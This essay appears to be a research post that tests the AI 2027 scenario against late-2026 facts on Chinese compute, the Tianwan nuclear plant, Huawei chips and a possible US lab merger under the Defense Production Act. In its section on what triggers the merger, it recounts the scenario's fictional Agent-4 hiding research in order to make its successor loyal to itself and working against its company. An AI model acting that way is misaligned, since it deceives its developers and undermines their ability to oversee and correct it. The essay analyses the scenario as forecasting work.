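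But putting so many chips in one place also creates an obvious military target. In AI 2027, the White House asks the Pentagon in August 2027 for a plan to attack Chinese data centers physically. Airgapping doesn't protect against missiles, and a strike on Tianwan could disable most of China's AI-relevant compute at once. The danger of releasing radiation from the reactors next door might deter a strike, but it would be very risky for China to rely on that.

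### The real Tianwan plant

Tianwan is a real nuclear plant on the coast of Jiangsu province in eastern China. China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) holds half of the company that owns and runs it. Russia supplied the first four reactors. The fifth and sixth are Chinese designs, and the last two are Russian.

In the scenario, Tianwan is the world's largest nuclear plant in mid-2026. It was not yet the largest then, but should be in 2027. World Nuclear News' *Tianwan moves step closer to becoming world's biggest nuclear power plant* (2026) ranks it second in November 2026, with 7.9 GW from seven reactors. Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa is first with 8.2 GW, although most of its reactors are offline. The ranking omits South Korea's Hanul, perhaps because it counts the two newest reactors there as a separate plant. Hanul's eight reactors together have about 8.6 GW, which would put Tianwan third.

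Tianwan was smaller still in mid-2026, when its six reactors had a capacity of about 6.6 GW, roughly the same as two other Chinese plants. Its seventh reactor entered commercial operation on December 1, according to World Nuclear News' *Seventh unit at Tianwan site commissioned* (2026). The eighth should follow in 2027 and bring the total to about 9.1 GW, more than any other plant has now.

That is enough for the scenario's zone, at least through 2027. The 4 GW it needs in August is about half of Tianwan's present capacity. The scenario's figures come to 1,000 watts per H100e in February and 800 in August, compared with Dean's world averages of about 700 for 2026 and 550 for 2027. The zone's higher figures are reasonable because many of its chips are older designs that need more electricity for the same work.

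However, the power estimates might be too low. Dean assumes that an H100 in a data center uses about 1,000 watts, whereas Epoch AI's more recent figure is about 1,450. If the zone's chips were only as efficient as H100s, 5 million H100e would need 7.25 GW by Epoch AI's figure, nearly all that Tianwan can produce today.

Even on the scenario's own figures, the zone would start to need more power than the plant generates in 2028. If the chips that arrive after August 2027 need 550 to 670 watts per H100e, the zone's 9 million H100e in December would use 6 to 7 GW. CNNC expects all eight reactors to generate a little over 70 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 8 GW, and another few months of growth would use up the remaining power.

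Tianwan also supplies other customers through the East China power grid. CNNC equates 550 terawatt-hours with the yearly use of about 150 million Chinese households. At that rate, the zone's 4 GW could supply nearly 10 million households, and other power plants would have to replace that electricity.

The timing is harder to believe than the amount of power. In mid-2026, when the General Secretary makes his decision, the zone already has the power capacity for what would be the world's largest centralized cluster, although it is at least a year away from having the chips to use it. The reactors would be there, but a site on that scale also needs its own substations, power lines and cooling, and China could hardly have those ready by then unless construction had started well before he changed his mind.

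## How China's real compute compares with the scenario's zone

AI 2027 dates China's change of course to mid-2026, so that part of the scenario can now be checked. The scenario's figures for mid-2026 and February 2027 imply that the zone at Tianwan would have a little over 1 million H100e by early December 2026, about as much as the world's largest real data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

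China doesn't seem to have anything like the scenario's zone. The government has a big program for linking data centers, but it spreads them across the country, and the largest known sites have at most about a tenth of the zone's compute.

### What Beijing had done by December 2026

The evidence suggests that Beijing has not merged its AI companies, ordered them to share compute or sent new chips to one site. The evidence is much stronger for the last claim than for the first two.

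A site with a million H100e would be hard to hide. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, looked for large AI data centers across China's main computing regions. The one they studied most closely, which is among the biggest, had about 81,000 H100e. They didn't survey the whole country, but chip sales limit how large a site they could have missed. At their conversion rate, a million H100e would take about 1.3 million of Huawei's 910C chips, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

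China's AI developers also still look like competitors. As of March 2026, the large-model developers Zhipu and MiniMax had recently gone public and Moonshot was about to, according to Paul Triolo of the Asia Society in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on China's 15th Five-Year Plan. Investors would have little reason to buy shares in companies about to be absorbed into a national project. The plan, which sets policy through 2030, also promises leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach and partners in state-funded work.

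An order to share research would be much harder to detect, because sharing ideas, the first stage of pooling in AI 2027, would not show up in chip sales or satellite images. Such sharing could have begun without outsiders knowing.

The Five-Year Plan shows that AI matters more to China's leaders than it used to. It mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the 2021 plan, and calls on the country to "explore" both AGI and very large computing clusters. One of those clusters could someday resemble the scenario's zone. But most of the plan's AI policy is about using AI in industry, science and public services, which is very different from the scenario's all-out race to AGI.

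Slow AI progress does not explain the missed date well. At the pace the AI Futures Project estimated in August, the General Secretary would change course between late August 2026 and January 2027. But by November its forecasters thought progress was ahead of the scenario, so if he were reacting only to AI's capabilities, he should have acted by now.

The mistake overstates China's position. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project lists rapid Chinese pooling, starting in 2026 and nearly complete by 2027, among the assumptions it chose to avoid overstating America's lead. If China pools later, that lead should be larger.

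### Eastern Data Western Compute

China's real program is Eastern Data Western Compute, which the government launched in February 2022. It is meant to send data from the rich, crowded east to data centers in the interior, where the weather is cooler and wind and solar power are plentiful. In *More Than Meets the AI*, Hanso (2025) describes it as the fourth in a series of national projects, after three that moved water, electricity and gas across the country.

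The program has eight regional hubs containing ten clusters of data centers. Four of the hubs surround big urban areas: Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area near Hong Kong, and Chengdu and Chongqing. The others are in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia.

Direct investment in the hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion) by June 2024. The state-owned telecom companies are probably the leading investors, but the big private technology companies build there too. Hanso lists where each has invested:

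| Company | Hubs and clusters |
|---|---|
| Huawei | Wuhu, Horinger, Guizhou |
| Tencent | Ningxia, Guizhou |
| Alibaba | Zhangjiakou |
| Baidu | Greater Bay Area, Ningxia |
| ByteDance | Wuhu, Greater Bay Area |
| China Mobile | Guizhou, Chengdu, Wuhu, Qingyang, Horinger |
| China Telecom | Zhangjiakou, Chongqing, Horinger, Yangtze River Delta, Greater Bay Area, Guizhou |
| China Unicom | Zhangjiakou, Wuhu, Shaoguan, Horinger |

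Most of these companies have split their data centers between regions, and no region dominates. In 2024, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Qingyang in Gansu and Shaoguan in Guangdong each reported between 50 and 55 EFLOPS. (One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second.)

In April 2026, China's leaders made the computing network one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, power, telecommunications, city pipelines and logistics. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that by September more than 70 transmission corridors linked the main hubs and regions. A national platform, intended to "centrally pool" computing resources, was connecting local platforms in 31 provincial-level regions. The network also appears in new central guidelines on economic development, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing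 network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026).

The platform is a marketplace where over 200 providers offer services to more than 10,000 business users. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina collection that the network is meant to route work to data centers with spare capacity, so that China gets more out of the chips it already has. This helps many users a little but doesn't raise the fraction of China's compute that is pooled in AI 2027's sense. The network could still make that kind of pooling easier later, because the government would already know where the chips are and have a way to send jobs to them.

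A draft plan could give the Chinese state more control over new chips. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the plan calls for spending 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centers over five years. According to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, at least 80% of the technology would come from Chinese suppliers. State-owned China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites and link them into a single grid. The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips* reports that most of the money would come from long-term government bonds and state investment funds.

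The state would then decide where many of the new chips go, as it does to fill the scenario's zone, but the plan calls for a network of many sites. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already announced the same total in January 2025. That total comes to about $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies were set to invest $760 billion in 2026.

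### Why the data centers are scattered and half empty

One of Beijing's goals was for poorer provinces to share in the digital economy, and putting all the computing power in one place would have worked against that. Local officials also wanted to build data centers because the centers brought subsidies and helped them meet targets. China had nearly 150 AI computing centers running by late 2024 and almost 400 more planned or under construction, according to a state newspaper cited in ChinaTalk's *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*.

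Many of these centers don't have enough customers. Hanso reports that the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters used 34% to 41% of their racks, below the 60% target set in a 2021 government plan. ChinaTalk describes a center more than 20 kilometers outside one western city that had filled less than half of its racks and was running its installed servers at less than 30% of capacity.

One problem is the cost of moving data. A private one-gigabit-per-second line costs about 160,000 yuan a month and can account for 75% of the total cost of some jobs. Some routes are also roundabout; data from Qingyang, for example, goes west to Lanzhou before heading back east. Because the sites use different hardware and software, some jobs from the east can't run in the west. Many western centers ended up mostly storing data, so Chinese analysts have started to call the project Eastern Data Western Storage.

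Cheap electricity also turned out to matter less than planners had thought. They argued that electricity can make up 70% of a data center's operating costs, but those costs are small next to the price of the chips and the building. ChinaTalk puts electricity at about 5% of the total three-year cost of a 400-megawatt site. Companies have therefore often preferred places just outside the big eastern cities, where they can find engineers and customers. Hebei (next to Beijing), Guangdong and Jiangsu have the most data center capacity, ahead of any western province.

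The empty racks would help a government that decided to pool its compute, because it could put new chips in existing buildings instead of waiting for a site at Tianwan. But the racks wouldn't add any chips, and the weak links between regions would make it hard to train one model across several hubs.

### How much of the world's compute China has

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. That is about 1 million H100e, less than any single top American cloud company owned. AI 2027 gives China 12% in mid-2026. Since its total doubles in the preceding year, the scenario implies that China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, twice Epoch AI's estimate.

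A third figure, 11.5%, appears in *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's place in the AI race. It comes from the same Epoch AI data as the 5% but measures compute in gigawatts, the electric power that the chips need. The two shares imply a large difference in efficiency:

- In power, China has 11.5 ÷ 88.5 = 0.13 times as much as the rest of the world.
- In computing performance, it has 5 ÷ 95 = 0.053 times as much.
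- Dividing the first by the second gives about 2.5.

Chinese-owned chips therefore need about 2.5 times as much electricity as everyone else's to do the same work. Measuring in gigawatts makes China look much stronger in AI than it is. The 11.5% is close to the scenario's 12% only by coincidence, because AI 2027 measures compute in H100e.

Differences in what each source counts explain more of the gap. Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, while Dean's forecast includes some of both. Smuggling may be significant (one estimate is more than 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024), but Epoch AI doubts it could add the millions needed to come close to the American total. Renting probably adds more. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade site's summary of a South China Morning Post report, puts China's rented foreign compute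 at about 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

According to official figures reported by Xinhua, China had 2,185 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing capacity" in June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier. Chinese officials usually count calculations on 16-bit numbers, and an H100 does about 0.001 EFLOPS at that precision, so the total would be about 2.2 million H100e. If the world's stock grew 2.6 times a year from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, it was around 32 million by June 2026.

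| Way of counting | Date | China's share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned, in H100e | End of 2025 | just over 5% |
| Chips owned, in gigawatts | Early 2026 | 11.5% |
| Official capacity, in H100e | June 2026 | about 7% |
| Official capacity plus rented foreign compute, in H100e | Mid-2026 | about 10% |
| AI 2027, in H100e | Mid-2026 | 12% |

The fourth row is probably the fairest comparison with the scenario. It shows 3.2 million H100e, slightly more than the scenario's 3 million. China's share of the world total is lower only because the rest of the world also has more chips than Dean expected. The estimate is rough, since the official figure may include chips too weak to meet Dean's definition. If China's own chips were still only 5% of the world total in mid-2026, adding the rented compute would raise its share to 8%.

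So AI 2027 was fairly close on how much compute China could use, though somewhat high on its share. But almost a third of that compute is in other countries, where Beijing can't order anyone to send the chips to Tianwan.

### The Horinger data center

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the ten clusters in Eastern Data Western Compute, and Huawei has one of China's largest AI data centers there. Cottier and Bye estimated its size mainly from satellite images. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units outside a building show roughly how much power the equipment inside can use. They left out one part of the campus because it had so little cooling. Four other buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

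They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower, and another showed colored "ghosts" around the fans, which meant they were turning. Three of the four buildings seemed to be running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site's entry in a data center directory, projects that the fourth will start in late December. It assumes only about 76% of the racks are full, the rate reported for the area, which leaves 170 megawatts in use.

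Cottier and Bye estimated which chips Horinger contains from Huawei's sales over time, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use. Their estimate is about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together make 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is around 7% of Colossus 2's compute, or about 12% at the top of the interval. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed, only Huawei's data center at Wuhu and VNET's at Bayin Ulanqab probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

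Horinger is therefore a fair measure of how far China has concentrated its chips. It has about 4% or 5% of the compute inside the country, while the scenario's zone has 40% of China's total by February 2027. The site also doesn't seem to be growing into anything like the zone. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, while the zone has 9 million in December 2027.

AI 2027 also seems to underestimate how much electricity the zone would need. Horinger's chips use about 2,100 watts per H100e, while the scenario assumes 800 watts for the zone in August 2027. At Horinger's rate, the zone's 5 million H100e would need 10.5 GW, more than Tianwan will be able to produce even with its eighth reactor. Smuggled Nvidia chips would lower the average, but the zone would still have much less power to spare than the scenario implies.

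### Whether the forecast neglected Huawei

On April 10, 2025, a week after AI 2027 came out, Huawei announced the CloudMatrix 384. It connects 384 of Huawei's 910C chips so tightly that they can share memory and work almost as one machine, which helps run large reasoning models quickly. Some readers took it as evidence that Dean's compute forecast had neglected China. The forecast's chapter on chip production covers TSMC and its suppliers and contains almost nothing on Chinese manufacturing.

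The criticism is true of that chapter. But the forecast included Huawei's chips in the country's total, and in the scenario they make up more than half of China's new compute.

The AI Futures Project defended its view of the compute gap in *Why America Wins*. It argues that CloudMatrix matches Nvidia's best system only by using about twice as much chip area and memory, which might make it twice as expensive to manufacture. The project also estimates that export controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese companies by about 60%, and that these companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did. Together, these estimates suggest that American companies bought about 6.4 times as much compute that year (4 × 1.6), which fits the project's claim that the United States would keep its fivefold advantage.

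The essay also separates designing a chip from making it. CloudMatrix relied on wafers from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung in South Korea. If Huawei had to use Chinese suppliers for both, its costs would probably rise further.

Sales since then suggest that Dean was, if anything, too optimistic about how many chips Huawei would make. The scenario has China add 2 million 910Cs in the year to mid-2026, more than twice the 907,000 that Epoch AI estimates Huawei had sold in total by the end of March. But Epoch AI counts each 910C as 0.76 H100e, while AI 2027 counts it as 0.4. The two errors nearly cancel out, so Huawei's sales come to about 690,000 H100e, compared with 800,000 in the scenario.

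In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of it as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory that year, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI also describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

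American export policy could change China's total much faster than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States let China buy 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so those chips alone would roughly equal all the compute that AI 2027 gives China in mid-2026.

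The AI Futures Project's defense depends on AI taking off soon. The group thinks China may be able to make large numbers of advanced chips by the early 2030s if export controls stay as weak as they are, and it agrees that China would be in a strong position if the takeoff came that late.

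## The American merger under the Defense Production Act

In AI 2027, the United States pools its compute only in the slowdown ending, more than a year after China starts to. For most of 2027, the White House steers OpenBrain through a defense contract and lets the company's competitors keep operating. The merger comes in November, after OpenBrain has given up much of its lead to make its AI safer.

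### From a rejected memo to a contingency plan

Nationalization first comes up in February 2027, when OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government. The model's hacking skills move AI from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone suggests nationalizing OpenBrain, and a staffer writes the President a memo with options ranging from business as usual to a full takeover. But his advisers on the matter are tech industry leaders, who warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs." The President only adds some security requirements to OpenBrain's contract with the Defense Department.

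Nationalizing OpenBrain would have put someone else in charge of the largest American project, but it wouldn't have pooled any compute, because the project would have gained no chips.

By August, OpenBrain's AI makes research on algorithms go 25 times faster, and officials worry that even a small lead in AI could decide a war. That month, the White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) if America's lead is threatened. The government would take the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%.

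The AI Futures Project admits in a footnote that the merger would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' CEOs resisted. It suggests that the government might win them over by bringing them into the project. In July, before the merger, the trailing companies push for regulations to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because the President already supports OpenBrain.

In October, a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. The government expands its contract with OpenBrain again to create an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. It also considers replacing OpenBrain's CEO but drops the idea after employees protest. The President's power over OpenBrain still rests largely on a contract that the company signed.

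### What triggers the merger

The scenario's two endings split when the Oversight Committee decides whether to keep using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. Two members changing sides would therefore reverse the decision.

After the vote to slow down, researchers discover that Agent-4 has been hiding its work on how AI models think, which it planned to use to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, a model that has to reason in readable English. Safer-1 is much easier to monitor but less capable. It speeds up research on algorithms by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

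OpenBrain has therefore spent October building a weaker model than the one it had in September. DeepCent was only two months behind and hasn't slowed down. The President wants to protect the American lead, so he starts negotiating with the other companies.

In AI 2027, the United States merges its AI projects only if its lead is threatened, however capable AI becomes. In the race ending, OpenBrain has an even more powerful model by November, but DeepCent has fallen from two months behind to three. Because the American lead has grown, the White House doesn't need its contingency plan, and the American projects never merge.

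The August plan doesn't specify what would have to threaten the lead, so another stolen model or a Chinese breakthrough might have triggered it, as well as a deliberate slowdown.

### The terms of the merger

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the President uses the DPA to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the top five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The project calls the result a "soft nationalization." The companies' leaders don't sue, and they accept token payments instead of holding out for enormous sums.

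In return, the leaders and much of their staff join OpenBrain. They want a say in how OpenBrain runs the project, both to keep some of their power and because they trust its safety record less than OpenBrain does. The Oversight Committee grows to include five to ten tech executives and five to ten government officials, among them the President. The whole committee must approve changes to the document that describes how the AI should behave. Members can also read each other's conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for one of them to use the AI in a plot against the rest.

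The merger gives OpenBrain five times DeepCent's compute:

| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's share of world compute | 20% | 50% |
| Other US companies' share of world compute | 50% | 20% |
| US total | 70% | 70% |
| OpenBrain's share of US compute (the pooled fraction) | 29% | 71% |

The remaining 20% of world compute stays out because it is scattered among small clusters, runs critical applications, or is too hard to gather or bring up to the project's security standards. China leaves out about a quarter of its compute in August for similar reasons, so the two countries pool similar fractions of their compute.

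The 30 percentage points transferred to the leader are 60% of what the other American companies had. The leader's four main competitors have 45 points in Dean's forecast, so they could supply all 30 by selling two thirds of their compute. The scenario doesn't identify the fifth company.

A merger of AI developers can bring 50% of AI compute into one project only if the market has already moved most chips to a few of them. At the end of 2025, the five largest American developers used about 38% of the AI compute that was probably running. Even if the government had merged all five completely, the new project would have been well short of 50%. To reach that share, it would also have had to take chips from ordinary cloud customers.

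The timing is also optimistic. OpenBrain has its larger share by December, so the companies have only a few weeks to agree, hand over their data centers and secure them. The chips don't have to move, which saves some time. SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google moved compute between rivals within months, but SpaceX sold willingly and at full price.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the DPA during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts still in force. Title I covers priority orders and allocation, Title III covers financial support for production, and Title VII includes voluntary agreements between companies.

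According to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, federal agencies can give a contract a priority rating, which requires the company to put it ahead of unrated work. The rating also applies to orders the contractor places with its suppliers. If the Pentagon rated its contract with OpenBrain, OpenBrain might be able to place rated orders for computing with Google or Amazon, which would have to fill them before unrated ones.

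The Commerce Department's rules for these orders limit how much compute OpenBrain could get this way. A supplier can refuse an order if the buyer won't pay its usual price. It can also refuse to provide something that it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. SpaceX would have trouble using the second exception now that it rents chips to its competitors, but a company that had used all its chips itself could try.

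Allocation is the stronger power. Section 101 of the act lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defense. Chips, cloud computing and data centers seem to fit those categories. The Commerce Department's rules even allow orders that make a company stop producing something or divert its facilities from one project to another. In AI 2027, the White House considers something close to this in August 2027.

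However, the same rules allow allocation only when priority orders aren't enough. They also call for spreading the burden so that no company has to give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Closing five companies' main AI projects for the benefit of a sixth would be hard to defend under that standard.

Before the government can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market generally, the President must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that meeting defense needs in any other way would seriously disrupt civilian supply. Advanced AI chips might well qualify. But the government has rarely used its allocation power in recent decades, so there are few precedents. One is from 2020, when it restricted exports of masks and other protective equipment during the pandemic.

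Voluntary agreements best fit the friendly version of the merger. They let competitors cooperate in ways that might otherwise break antitrust law, as long as the government approves and supervises the plan. The companies could use one to share research or divide work between their data centers, but a permanent sale of most of their compute goes well beyond the cooperation these agreements usually cover.

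The government took a step toward using this power in 2026, though for munitions and supply chains rather than AI. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reports that on June 11, President Trump found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs." The act requires this finding before the President consults companies about a voluntary agreement.

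The act also lets the government call industry executives into service from a volunteer pool. The trailing companies' leaders could perhaps join the project this way, though that wouldn't settle who owned the companies' chips.

The US government has used the DPA on AI developers before, but only to get information. In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that relied on the act to make companies report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

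### Whether the President could force a sale

The DPA no longer contains a general power to take property. The original act had one in Title II, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group.

In the best-known precedent, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days after the seizure. The Court pointed out that Congress had provided ways to take property, including one in the DPA, and that Truman hadn't followed them. A President who tried to seize data centers in 2027 would have a weaker legal case than Truman did, because that part of the DPA is no longer in force.

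Some other laws allow seizures in narrower cases. The Selective Service law, for example, lets the President take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. But the government would then be in charge of the plant, and the law wouldn't obviously allow it to hand the plant to a private competitor.

The DPA probably couldn't force a company to sell its compute to OpenBrain or to close its AGI project permanently. But OpenBrain doesn't need to own the chips. Allocation orders giving it the use of them for a year would cover the rest of the takeoff in AI 2027, and a competitor that had lost most of its chips couldn't do much frontier research even if its project stayed open. The government might get nearly all the benefits of the merger through temporary orders, if the courts allowed them.

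Even if the government had a good case, the companies could ruin the plan just by delaying it. A judge could suspend the orders while the lawsuit went on, and in November 2027 the United States can't spare two months. Asking Congress for a clearer law doesn't look promising either, since by October many of its members want to stop AI altogether.

### What the companies' consent is worth

The AI Futures Project recognizes most of this, and says the merger is politically and legally possible because the leaders cooperate. It is harder to establish whether those leaders can give away everything they do in the scenario.

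Dean expects the leading company's own data centers, with 6% of the world's compute, to cost about $90 billion. At that rate, the 30 percentage points in the merger would be worth about $450 billion. This estimate is rough because older chips lose value quickly. It is about 15 times the $30.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for all DPA activities in fiscal 2027, and far more than OpenBrain could easily pay with its 2026 revenue of $35 billion.

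If the government took the compute by force, the Constitution would require it to pay fair compensation. The token payments are possible only because the sale is voluntary. But Google's parent company and Meta have outside shareholders, who would lose most of the value of those data centers and wouldn't get seats on the Oversight Committee. These shareholders could sue even if the CEOs didn't.

Many of the chips also belong to someone else. Anthropic, for example, rents most of its compute, so it can't sell those chips. It could only transfer its leases, and the owners would probably want OpenBrain to keep paying the rent.

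A formal order under the DPA could still be useful in a friendly merger. Section 707 protects companies from liability for damages that result from complying with an order. A company that cut off its cloud customers to make room for OpenBrain could use that as a defense. It might also help executives explain to shareholders why they had accepted so little, although it isn't clear that the protection would apply to that decision if they had negotiated the order themselves.

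This makes the merger more believable as a deal that the DPA helps along than as a use of government force. It also makes the merger easier to stop, because the November version needs five companies to agree within a few weeks, while the August plan needs only the President's decision.

### The act's expiration date

Most of the DPA is due to expire on December 11, 2026. A stopgap funding law extended the deadline from September 30 (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the law 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

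Most of the Defense Production Act lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress has relied on short extensions since then. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists some sections that don't expire with the rest, including the ones on voluntary agreements and protection from damages. If the rest lapsed again, the President couldn't issue new priority or allocation orders, but companies could still make voluntary agreements.

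Congress has always revived the act so far. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. It also counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, one of which lasted from October 1990 through August 1991. A merger in November 2027 would depend on whatever version of the act Congress had passed by then.

The main proposal is the DPA Modernization Act, which would renew the law through September 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. The bill would let the President use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit would be weak, since the President can declare a national emergency himself.

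The bill would also let the President control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for no more than a year, plus 180 days if he reported to Congress that the extension was essential (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). That limit would be a real restriction in most shortages, but it would hardly matter in AI 2027, where AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in less than a year.

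### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic drop its conditions on military use of its model Claude. The company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. Hegseth's threatened alternative was to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work.

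Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, objected that the two threats contradicted each other, because using the DPA implied that Claude was essential to national security while the supply-chain label implied that the company was a danger to it. The Pentagon went ahead with the label, so the courts didn't have to decide whether the DPA could force an AI company to change its terms.

The court rulings were about the label, and their outcomes differed. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both. In August, a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next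 Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority on the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Every AI developer can influence its models, so the government might be able to make the same argument about any of them. A company that depended on federal contracts would have a strong reason to cooperate. In AI 2027, the President could use a threat like that to get reluctant CEOs to negotiate.

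But the Pentagon wanted a model and the right to decide how to use it. It didn't ask Anthropic for chips, and the label moves a company away from government work rather than into a government project. The dispute also didn't stop Anthropic from getting more compute through its deal with SpaceX.

The case also casts doubt on the scenario's assumption that nobody sues. Anthropic went to court over a contract dispute that left its main business intact, and the legal fight was still going on more than eight months after Hegseth's threat. The trailing companies in AI 2027 have much more to lose. They might still accept the merger if they believed that superintelligence was weeks away and that refusing would leave them with no say in it, which is roughly their position in the scenario.

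### Government ownership stakes

The government could also try to gain influence by buying shares. In August 2025, it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Pentagon leaders were considering stakes in big defense contractors.

Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*, reports that a Senate defense panel wants guardrails on the Pentagon's direct investments, along with an oversight board and regular briefings. The House's Defense Production Act bill would limit equity investments made under that act. Both proposals suggest that lawmakers expect the government to keep buying stakes, but they are general rules, and neither is a plan to take over AI companies.

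A minority stake wouldn't do much to pool compute. The government got no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. To decide whose work runs on a company's chips, it would need a controlling stake or special rights written into the deal.

When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the U.S. government negotiated a "golden share" that lets the President veto certain decisions, such as closing plants. A similar share in an AI company might let the government stop it from selling its data centers abroad. But a veto can't make a company hand over chips it would rather keep, which pooling requires.

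Owning shares could even make the government less willing to merge the companies. If it held 10% of each trailing developer, it would lose money by closing their projects in exchange for token payments. That loss would be small compared with what the White House thinks is at stake in November 2027, but in a calmer period it would be another reason to keep the companies separate.

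## How the pooled shares set the US–China gap in AI 2027

In AI 2027, American companies together have seven times as much compute as China in August 2027, but OpenBrain has only twice as much as DeepCent. This is because China has pooled nearly all of its compute in one project, while American compute is still divided among competing companies.

### The ratio before and after the merger

The AI Futures Project gives OpenBrain 20% of the world's AI-relevant compute in August and DeepCent 10%, so the compute ratio is 2. After the merger, OpenBrain has 50% and the ratio is 5. Both numbers follow from the national shares and the pooled fractions:

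compute ratio = (US share ÷ China's share) × (US pooled fraction ÷ China's pooled fraction)

- Before the merger: 7 × (0.29 ÷ 1) = 2
- After the merger: 7 × (0.71 ÷ 1) = 5

If both countries pooled the same fraction, the ratio would be 7, however large or small that fraction was.

These ratios treat all of China's compute as DeepCent's. Using the scenario's narrower count, in which DeepCent has 75% of China's compute, the ratio is 2.7 before the merger and 6.7 after it. The merger brings the ratio close to the national ratio of 7 because the United States pools 71% of its compute, nearly the same share as China.

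AI 2027 may give OpenBrain 20% of the world's compute slightly early. Dean forecasts that the leading company will use 16% from March to August 2027, 18% from August to December, and 20% only at the end of the year. Dividing 16% and 18% by China's 10% gives ratios of 1.6 and 1.8. Dean's December figures, 20% for the leader and 12% for China, give a ratio of 1.7.

The leader also has twice DeepCent's compute in February, when the zone at Tianwan holds only 40% of China's compute. By Dean's figures, the leader has about 7 million H100e in early 2027, so DeepCent would need 3.5 million, or 70% of China's total. DeepCent must therefore already be using many chips outside the zone. Filling the zone over the next six months improves security but hardly changes the balance of compute.

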